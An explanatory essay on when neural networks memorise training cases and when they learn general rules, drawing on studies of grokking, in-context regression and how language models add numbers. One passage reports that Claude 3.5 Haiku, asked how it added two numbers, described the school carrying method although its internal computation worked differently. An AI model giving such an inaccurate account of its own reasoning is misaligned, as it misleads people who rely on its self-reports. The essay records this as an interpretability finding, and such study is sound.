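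Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The network sees up to 16 examples. In each one, **x** is a list of eight random numbers and *y* is **w**·**x** (the two lists multiplied item by item and added up) plus noise. The network predicts *y* for each new **x**. In training, **w** comes from a fixed set of *M* tasks, but the inputs and noise are new every time. The test uses tasks from outside the set.

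There are two ideal procedures. The first stores all *M* training tasks, checks how well each one fits the examples, and takes a weighted average:

ŵ = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ **w**ᵢ, with *q*ᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − **w**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits badly gets a weight close to zero. The second procedure is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that stores no tasks and works for any **w**:

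ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**,

where X is the table of inputs seen so far, **y** is the list of their answers and I is the identity matrix.

The stored list has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, because a few noisy examples never fully identify the task that produced them, and knowing the candidates helps. The mix of tasks would therefore still matter with unlimited capacity, unlike in exact addition. Ridge regression is closer to the imperfect solver of the example, since it works on any task but does slightly worse than the list on the training tasks.

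With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the list, as good as possible on training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more training sequences without adding any tasks. As expected, the extra training brought it closer to the list when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the list still had a lower training loss.

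When Raventós and colleagues lengthened **w** from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so coverage cannot be the only reason a general rule beats stored special cases.

The threshold also depended on the network. A network with four layers and half the width of the main eight-layer one had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this smaller network wider or deeper raised the threshold, so the larger versions needed more tasks before they switched from the stored tasks to the general rule. Widening the eight-layer network made no difference, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that it was already past the size at which capacity matters. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

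The networks may have been limited more by computation than by storage, because the list procedure has to compare the examples with every stored task in a single forward pass. The larger network has about 1.6 million parameters in its layers by the usual count for this design, eight times as many as the smaller one. Its threshold is also about eight times as high, which would fit a storage limit. But at the 3.5 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store each of the 262,144 numbers in 32,768 tasks with about 21 bits, which is far more precision than noisy examples call for.

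Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network with too many tasks to store precisely keeps a blurred list of them instead. To model the blurred list, they replaced each stored task with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred list, so it had learned something closer to the general method.

### A formula for the switch

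In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) set out to predict when a network behaves like a list of stored cases and when it behaves like a general method. They call these the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor, and compared them in three settings.

The first setting was the regression task just described. In the second, the network was given balls drawn from one of *D* training urns, each with its own mix of ball types, and predicted the next ball. The memorising predictor compares the draws with every training urn. The generalising predictor counts each type drawn so far, adds one to every count, and turns the counts into proportions, which works for any urn. In the third setting, the network labelled an item, given a series of labelled items. The memorising predictor ignores the series and recalls labels from training,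 while the generalising predictor copies labels from similar items in the series.

The formula treats the two predictors as rival hypotheses about the training data. As in Dasgupta's urns, Bayes' rule in logarithms adds the evidence to the prior. The log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

η(*N*, *D*) = γ *N*^(1−α) Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*)^β,

where *N* is the amount of training, *D* is the task diversity, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the network's behaviour.

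The first term is the evidence, where Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would give every training sequence full weight, so its evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. Networks learn less from each additional example. The gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*^α, and summing 1/*n*^α over all steps up to *N* gives a total that grows roughly as *N*^(1−α).

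The second term is the prior, which favours predictors with short descriptions. A predictor with description length *K* has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*K*^β), so Δ*K*^β stands for ln 2 · (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β), where M is the memorising predictor and G is the generalising one. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a procedure, so Wurgaft and colleagues ran several compression programs on each predictor's code and data and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor's description grows with *D* because it includes the whole list of tasks.

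The network's answer should then be a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight σ(η) on the memorising one and 1 − σ(η) on the generalising one, where σ converts the log odds η into a probability.

Early in training *N* is small, so the second term dominates and the shorter, general predictor wins although it fits the training tasks less well. The evidence keeps accumulating, and in time the memorising predictor can overtake it. Setting η to zero gives the moment when they are level:

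*N*\* = (Δ*K*^β / (γ Δ*L*))^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks makes the list longer and reduces its advantage in loss, and both changes increase the fraction. The exponent is greater than 1, so *N*\* grows even faster. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction would quadruple the training time. Once there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers, Δ*L* is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

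Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps of network behaviour. Each map covered different amounts of training and numbers of tasks in 11 training runs. For each map, they fitted the formula's three numbers on part of the data and used them to predict the rest. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. In classification, the average agreement was 0.92, and for the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. Removing any one of the three numbers made the formula noticeably worse. An earlier method, which fits the blend separately at every point, would need more than 900 fitted numbers for many of these maps.

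The formula needed a correction in three classification conditions, where the networks memorised a handful of items much more readily than it predicted. The compressed code for recalling a few labels was about as long as the code for copying a label from the input, but recall was evidently much easier for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the description length of the general predictor by five in those conditions, which restored most of the fit. As with Bayes' rule and Dasgupta's hidden units, the length of a rule in ordinary code is only a rough guide to how difficult the rule is for a network.

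#### From the general rule to the list

In all three settings, some networks drifted from generalising to memorising. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them almost at once, and those trained on many often still generalised after 100,000 steps. Networks trained on an intermediate number became good at new tasks early in training and later lost much of that ability. Other researchers had already reported this loss, which they call transient generalisation. In the urn setting, the time networks took to switch to memorising grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula predicts, although the last two switches Wurgaft and colleagues observed came later than predicted.

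This led to a disagreement about the threshold. Raventós and colleagues had found that, with enough tasks, longer training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this considers the network's distance from the general solution but ignores its distance from the memorising one. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network was still approaching the general solution, but it was approaching the memorising solution faster. They expect it would eventually move away from the general solution.

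That is an extrapolation, because the switch did not happen in those runs. They also used far fewer tasks than the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported. In that work, training the small network for four times as long did not change its threshold. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because if the switch takes longer than anyone trains, a network trained on more tasks than the threshold behaves as if it had adopted the rule permanently.

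Widening the feedforward layers, which hold many of a transformer's parameters, made networks memorise more. In the formula, β fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalise complexity less. Since β is a fitted number, this describes the effect of width without explaining it. Still, the result suggests that limited capacity can act as a penalty on complexity as well as a hard limit, so a network with room to store the special cases may still not do so for a long time.

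### When both solutions fit

In the invented example, an exact solver and 100 tricks both score 100% once the network has 100 units. The average loss is then the same for both, so something else in training must determine which one the network learns.

The best-known experiments of this kind concern grokking, in which a network first learns its training examples perfectly but fails on all others, then learns the others perfectly too after much more training. A standard task is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs. It can get every training answer right either by storing the answers in a lookup table or by learning a rule.

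In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the choice to weight decay. They call the parts of a network that carry out one solution a circuit. The training loss has two parts:

L = L_answers + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty (it has no connection with the α above). The first part keeps falling as the network gives more confident answers, which require larger outputs and hence larger parameters. The second part pushes the parameters down. A circuit is efficient if it produces large outputs from small parameters, and training gradually shifts weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

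Grokking then needs two circuits that both do well in training, only one of which generalises. The general circuit must be more efficient than the other but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with these properties and reproduced the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the network never generalised, and when both circuits learned at the same speed, it generalised without delay.

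The number of training examples matters because the table has to store each new example, while the rule stays the same. To measure this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so many correct examples that the rule produced nearly all of their output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, but the generalising networks did not. However, efficiency varied widely between random starts, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

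There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. In the invented example, it would be 40 types, since an exact solver is less efficient than stored special cases for covering 30 types but more efficient for covering 50.

Their theory led Varma and colleagues to predict an effect they had not seen reported, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network on all the pairs until it had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. The drop appeared abruptly as the subset size decreased, at a size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory also predicts this, because a stronger penalty applies to both circuits alike.

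Ungrokking shows how much the problem distribution can matter even when the network has enough capacity for the general solution. After a network had learned the rule, further training on only some of the original problems was enough to replace it with a table of stored answers, although the rule still gave the right answer to every remaining problem.

Near the critical size, both circuits can also contribute to the output. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six settled at middling accuracy on unseen pairs. They suspect that many of these would have reached perfect accuracy with more training.

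Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because grokking also happens without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suppose that ordinary training has a similar effect. Their theory covers only the size of the parameters. They list limited room inside a layer and interference between circuits among the constraints it leaves out.

In grokking, a model moves from memorising to generalising, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues observed a drift in the opposite direction. The directions differ because in modular addition, a memorised table has no lasting advantage in training loss over the general rule, and takes more resources to maintain. In the regression and urn tasks, a memorised list predicts the training data better than the rule does, and with enough training this outweighs the list's greater length.

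### Network size and the speed of memorising

If a network memorises whenever it has the capacity, the delay between learning the training pairs and generalising, known as grokking, should first appear at the size where the network can just store the training answers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested this with small transformers on modular division, using half of all pairs for training. The smallest networks learned neither the training pairs nor the rest. Somewhat larger ones generalised as soon as they had learned the training pairs. The largest memorised first and generalised later.

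Networks whose estimated capacity was well above the size of the dataset still generalised without delay, contrary to the simple idea. The relative speed of memorising and generalising was a better predictor of when the delay began. The experiment measured how long each network took to fit the same amount of random data and how long it took to generalise on division. Small networks memorise slowly, because the data would fill a large part of their capacity, so they learn the rule first. In larger networks, memorising speeds up more than generalising does. The network size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which the delay began, though with a systematic offset.

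Curves fitted to these times also predicted that with larger datasets, for primes above about 168, no size of network would consistently memorise first. At 197 and 199, none of the tested sizes memorised first in all ten runs.

A small network can therefore learn a rule even when it has room to store all the training answers. The evidence that the rule saves room is weaker. For several primes, the smallest successful networks had slightly fewer parameters than storing those answers should require. The larger networks in the grokking range also learned the rule, but later, so extra capacity affected how networks reached the rule more than whether they learned it.

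### Small networks that extrapolate

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a much starker effect of size. They trained four transformers on 196 sums and differences of single digits and withheld the four expressions that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5) for testing. They ran each test expression ten times. They also trained networks of the same four designs to recite 50 capital cities.

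| Parameters in the arithmetic network | Correct on withheld expressions | Accuracy on capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The networks for capital cities were slightly larger. Barron and White conclude that small models have to learn the structure of a task because they cannot store the examples, while larger ones store them. The pattern held when they gave all the networks the same weight decay and switched off a second form of regularisation. The largest network still got none of the withheld expressions right after 1.5 million training steps.

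The evidence is very thin. The test contains only four distinct expressions, each repeated ten times, and Barron and White report no repeats with different random seeds. They chose the smallest network by increasing its width until it learned basic arithmetic, and they selected each network's best checkpoint using a score that included the withheld expressions. The largest network also differed in depth and had a learning rate a thousand times lower, so only the three smaller networks can be compared fairly.

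The smallest network had not learned to add either. On problems with inputs up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit inputs, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. Barron and White call its success narrow extrapolation. It probably placed the digits along a line and estimated 5 + 7 from 5 + 6 and 5 + 8. The harder test may exaggerate the failure somewhat, since numbers above 9 take two characters and the network had only seen one-character inputs.

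It is also doubtful that the smallest network lacked room for the answers. The 196 answers take about 4 bits each, or roughly 800 bits in total. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the lowest estimate above, the network's 1,460 parameters would hold nearly 1,200 bits. Its failure with the capital cities suggests that its usable capacity was lower, but the speed of memorising could explain the result as well as a lack of room.

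Circuit efficiency may explain why the larger networks never generalised. The complete task has only 200 expressions, and memorising a table that small may be more efficient than learning a rule. Varma and colleagues point out that when there are few possible inputs, even the full set may be below the critical size. Early in training, the 5,260-parameter network got a couple of the withheld sums right and then got them wrong again, which resembles the drift from general to memorised solutions.

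When Barron and White trained networks on arithmetic and capital cities together, none of them solved the withheld expressions. The three larger networks had already failed to solve them when trained on arithmetic alone, so their failure here adds no evidence. The smallest network's accuracy fell to 31% on addition and 39% on subtraction, so it could no longer reliably do even the sums it had practised. It no longer had enough capacity for the rule, whatever the reason for its earlier success.

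### Memory in learned algorithms

An older experiment provides better evidence that too much capacity can interfere with learning a general rule. In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) trained networks, which they call controllers, to operate a simple machine. A controller reads one symbol at a time from a tape or grid, moves the reading head and writes symbols to an output. One controller was a feedforward network with no memory of earlier steps. Others were recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step. Memory is a kind of capacity separate from the number of parameters, and it limits how much of the past the controller can use.

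The contrast is clearest in the task of reversing a string. The correct method is to move right until an end marker appears, then move left and copy each symbol. After training on strings of up to 10 symbols, the memoryless controller handled longer strings correctly. Recurrent controllers with 200 or 400 units had instead learned that the change of direction comes within ten steps, and on longer strings their choice of direction became uncertain. They had learned a regularity of the problem distribution, its maximum length, because they had enough memory to keep track of it. They had not memorised particular strings, since they did well on new strings of the familiar lengths.

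The fault appeared even when Zaremba and colleagues supplied the correct actions during training, so a poor search for those actions did not cause it. The memoryless controller had no way to count its steps, so it could not learn the wrong method.

The memoryless controller was perfect at copying, reversing and following arrows in tests of up to 20,000 steps, but it failed completely at adding two or three long numbers and at multiplying a long number by a single digit. These tasks all involve a carry, which a controller without memory cannot store. The recurrent controllers had mixed success. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that a controller should have enough memory for the algorithm but too little to track the length of the training examples.

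### Why small capacity can have opposite effects

The two accounts of limited capacity in the background section are each right for a different range of capacity, as the exact 40-unit solver in the invented example shows.

| Capacity | Ways to solve all 100 types | What the average loss favours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 units | None | Tricks for the common types |
| 40 to 99 units | The solver | The solver |
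| 100 units or more | The solver or 100 tricks | Neither |

A network cut from 100 units to 60 can no longer store the complete table but can still represent the rule, as the textbook account describes. If it is cut further to 20 units, it can no longer represent the rule and stores only part of the table, as happened when Dasgupta's network had two hidden units instead of eight. Small capacity therefore favours the rule when the rule needs fewer units than the stored cases, but favours the cases when the network is too small for an accurate rule.

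This also explains why a wider network moved towards exact Bayesian answers in Dasgupta's experiment but towards the stored list in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. In both cases, extra capacity let the network use the solution that needed more of it. In Dasgupta's experiment this was the exact rule, which needed more capacity than a rough approximation. In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues it was the list, which was longer than the general predictor but better suited to the training data.

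The range of capacities that can fit a general rule but not a complete table of cases is wide for some tasks and narrow for others. Single-digit arithmetic has so few cases that a rule saves little capacity over storing them all. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any network could store, so every network that can fit the rule for adding them falls within this range.

At the other extreme, some tasks have an exact rule that takes more steps than a forward pass allows. For these tasks, the network can only combine stored special cases with an imperfect solver. Until the network is large enough to store every problem, the best combination depends on how common each problem is.

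## Why arithmetic is less affected, and where it still is

Addition has an exact rule that is quick to run and takes far less capacity than a list of its special cases.

### The size of the table and the size of the rule

There are a million pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. Each sum lies between 0 and 1,998 and takes about 11 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 11 million bits. Morris and colleagues estimated that a network can store 3.6 bits per parameter, so it would need about 3 million parameters to store this table. A table for numbers of up to ten digits would need about 10²¹ parameters.

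The school method needs only a small table. For each pair of digits and each incoming carry, the table gives the digit to write down and the carry to pass on.

| Method | Entries | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, up to 3 digits | 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 3 million |
| Full table, up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 10²¹ |
| Digit-and-carry table, any length | 200 | 864 | 240 |

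The last row leaves out the control steps. A network also has to find the two digits in the current column, keep the carry and move on to the next column. These steps take some capacity, but they are the same for every sum.

Very small transformers can add. Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, an online contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It started when he gave the task to two AI coding agents, which produced networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Contestants may also set the parameters by hand. Such entries show that a design can represent addition, but not that training would find the right parameters. One of them, *TinyAdder*, has 36 parameters. An AI research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed one with 5, which got all 10,010 test sums right.

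These last figures understate the rule's size. *TinyAdder* counts a value copied to many places as one parameter and a connection that passes a number on unchanged as none, so its count leaves out wiring that makes up much of the method. The 5-parameter design also relies on writing the answer one digit at a time, which gives longer answers more forward passes. It can carry only because each digit it writes becomes part of the next input.

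The rule for addition is short, like the program for perfect chess, but it is also quick to run, taking about one step per column. The rule gives exact answers, so a network that has learned it cannot become more accurate by favouring common sums, such as 25 + 25, over rarer ones, such as 7,381 + 2,946.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have found exact rules of this kind inside trained networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, the task from the grokking experiments above. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, and after about 10,000 passes through that data it added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

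The network had not learned to carry. It placed the numbers on circles and added angles, a method that later researchers named the clock algorithm. An ordinary clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, shows the steps:

1. Each number becomes an angle. With 12 numbers, one step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0).
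2. The network combines the two points using the identities cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*. This gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°.
3. Every possible answer, with its own angle *C*, gets the score cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). The number 2 is at 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.
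4. The highest score wins.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours more than 0.99, leaving almost no margin. The network therefore used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart, and added up the scores. If all five circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, which reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowered the loss on unseen pairs. This is strong evidence that the network had learned a general solution. The solution doesn't need more steps for larger numbers, so one layer is enough.

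#### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They found a second method, the pizza algorithm, in networks without ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The clock algorithm has to multiply one input by another, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values.

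It also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have midpoints on this line, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to identify the midpoint's line, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

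The method fails if the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The network uses several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network kept 100% accuracy.

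The errors of a single pizza circle depend on the distance between the two numbers, not on how often the pair occurs. A network with room for only one circle could still learn any of several, each weak on different pairs. Training would presumably favour a circle whose weak pairs were rare, so the problem distribution would still matter.

#### Other versions of the rule

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a network that produces its answers as images.

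Modular multiplication looked harder until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it in terms of powers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add their positions in this list (second and third) and read off the fifth number, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Once a network has relabelled the numbers by position, it only needs to add them as on a clock, returning to the start of the list after the last position.

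Ordinary addition has carries, which a circle does not handle by itself. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained an accurate transformer for six-digit addition and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its attention heads and feedforward layers into a larger network and trained the result on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network used the copied parts for both operations.

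All these networks were trained only on arithmetic, and on a narrow range of problems, whereas a large language model learns arithmetic from text that is mostly about other subjects.

### How language models add short numbers

#### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models with between 6 billion and 70 billion parameters answer problems such as 226 − 68. The models received only the problem and had to answer immediately. Llama3-8B, the model studied most closely, represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token.

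About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, the correct answer, 158, fits many of these patterns, so the small increases add up to give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

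To check that the heuristics mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems matching that type fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other problems. They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training. The same heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

The relevant heuristics were present even when the model made a mistake. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but together those neurons pushed slightly less strongly toward the right answer. However, the classification was fairly loose, because a neuron counted as a heuristic if its strongest responses overlapped by more than 60% with a pattern the researchers had defined.

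#### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of a third, Llama3.1-8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number *a* by a combination of

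*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term places numbers along a line, and the others place them on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The line and one circle together make a helix. The period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the line gives the approximate size. To add 36 and 59, a model could move six tenths of a turn around the period-10 circle, then another nine tenths. It would end five tenths of the way around, so the last digit is 5. On the period-100 circle, turns of 0.36 and 0.59 add up to 0.95, which represents 95.

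Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in an addition problem given to GPT-J, then replaced the model's internal state for the new number with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true internal state of the original number and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. Later layers of GPT-J contained a helix for the sum *a* + *b*, which the last layers used to produce the answer.

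Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that these models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into one for the sum. They also found that the helix for the sum had a weaker causal role in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They suggest that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

#### An approximate path and a last-digit path

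In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They built a second model that imitates Haiku but has more interpretable parts, then tested their findings on the original.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, partly through something that works like an entry in a lookup table: if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so that is the answer. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1.

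The lookup entry was active in text far removed from ordinary sums. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where an observation began at minute 6 and had to end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year the model could find by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

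The model uses the same entry in such different texts, which is evidence that it has a reusable rule for last digits. However, Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as examples of what can happen inside the model.

#### How far the accounts agree

In all three studies, the model combines information about a number's size with information that repeats every few numbers. None found the school method of working column by column and carrying. Their findings may overlap more than the different terms suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to even sums has period 2, so Nikankin and colleagues could count it as a heuristic and Kantamneni and Tegmark as part of a helix.

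The two groups disagree about how the pieces combine. Nikankin and colleagues describe independent heuristics whose effects add up, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe neurons that carry out one geometric operation. Isolating the step that creates the sum could settle the disagreement, but neither group managed to do so. They also studied different ranges of problems. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained division and some other tasks less well than addition.

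None of the three studies shows a full general algorithm. The problems were short enough for each number to be a single token in most of the models, and the two-path method would be hard to extend to longer numbers. The rough estimate has to be within about 5 of the true sum for the last digit to pick out one number. That allows an error of around 5% for 36 + 59, but only about one part in four billion for two ten-digit numbers.

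Lack of storage cannot explain the mistakes on short sums. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 takes about 76,000 bits, or roughly 21,000 parameters. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, enough to store the general rule or even the whole table, but it still got almost a fifth of these sums wrong because it had not fully learned either one in training.

### Why sums still go wrong

#### A small share of the training text

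Arithmetic makes up a small share of ordinary text, so it contributes little to the average loss. Reducing the error on sums from 20% to zero may lower this loss less than a slight improvement in predicting common words. The allocation formula therefore gives addition few bits, and the model also sees few examples of it in training. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models, and all of them had more trouble with larger numbers. This fits the explanation, since larger numbers are generally rarer in text, but their sums may also be harder for other reasons.

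#### Tokens that hide digits

The 200-entry table works only if the network receives separate digits. Many language models receive blocks of digits instead. In Llama3.1-8B, every number from 0 to 999 is one token, so nothing in the input shows that 436 and 836 end in the same digit. The model has to learn the digits of each token from examples. If it treated each token as an indivisible symbol, its table would need 2 million entries, one for every pair of blocks with each possible carry, or about 6 million parameters. Blocks reduce the number of columns by two thirds, so addition takes fewer steps but more storage.

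Blocks can also be misaligned. If a tokeniser divides numbers from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567. The blocks then cover different columns, so the model has to align the digits before it can add the numbers.

Some models avoid this problem, such as Gemma-2-9B, which treats each digit as a separate token. Nikankin and colleagues note that their analysis might have given different results for such a model.

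#### Carries that travel

People add from right to left, but language models normally write the leftmost digit of the answer first. They must therefore compute the carry into that column before writing any of the columns that produce it.

The one or two columns to the right of a digit are usually enough to tell whether it receives a carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and always produce a carry. Another 45 add up to 8 or less and never do. The remaining 10 add up to exactly 9 and pass on whatever carry comes in. Suppose a network uses only the two columns to the right and assumes that there is no carry if both add up to 9. It will be right on about 96% of sums of two random ten-digit numbers and about 64% of sums of two random 100-digit numbers. It will always be wrong on sums such as 4,999,999,999 + 1, in which a carry passes through many columns that add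 up to 9.

This shortcut is a distribution-specific solution. It works well only because long runs of columns that add up to 9 are rare. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a transformer that does five-digit addition in a similar way, calculating each answer digit from its own column and the next two. Three columns are enough for nearly 99% of random five-digit sums. The network learned each answer digit separately, although there are 10 billion possible questions.

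A transformer could in principle work out a carry in a few steps instead of following it one column at a time. The nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9 determines the carry, and attention could find that column. But if long chains are rare in training, replacing the shortcut with this method would barely reduce the loss, so training only weakly favours the change. A test made up entirely of long chains would distinguish the two methods, because the shortcut would fail every time while an exact adder would do as well as on other problems.

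#### Lengths beyond the training range

Even an exact method may work only for numbers of the lengths seen in training, because training does not fully determine how a model handles longer ones. The 5-parameter adder in *Infinity Machine* marks positions with a wave that repeats every 11 places, so its design probably would not work for much longer numbers. The recurrent controllers of Zaremba and colleagues had a similar fault, since they had learned to depend on a change of direction within ten steps.

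*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested how well large language models add two numbers. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, it gave each model 100 random pairs and told it to write only the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading systems in 2025. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code, which usually calculated the sum with a short program.

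Errors in carrying and in lining up the columns made up at least 55.6% of each model's mistakes, including 62.9% of GPT-5's, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This suggests that the models had learned to add digits and mostly failed at keeping track of carries and columns. It does not show how much of the decline comes from unfamiliar lengths, because longer sums also offer more opportunities for error.

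### Multi-digit multiplication

Multiplication needs more work per digit. Write *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on for the digits of one number, starting from the right, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on for the other. The school method then amounts to

*s*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ over all *i* + *j* = *k*,

*c*ₖ = the last digit of (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁),

*r*ₖ = the rest of that number, carried to the next column.

For 12 × 34, *s*₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. *s*₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. *s*₂ is 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carried 1 gives 4. The answer is 408.

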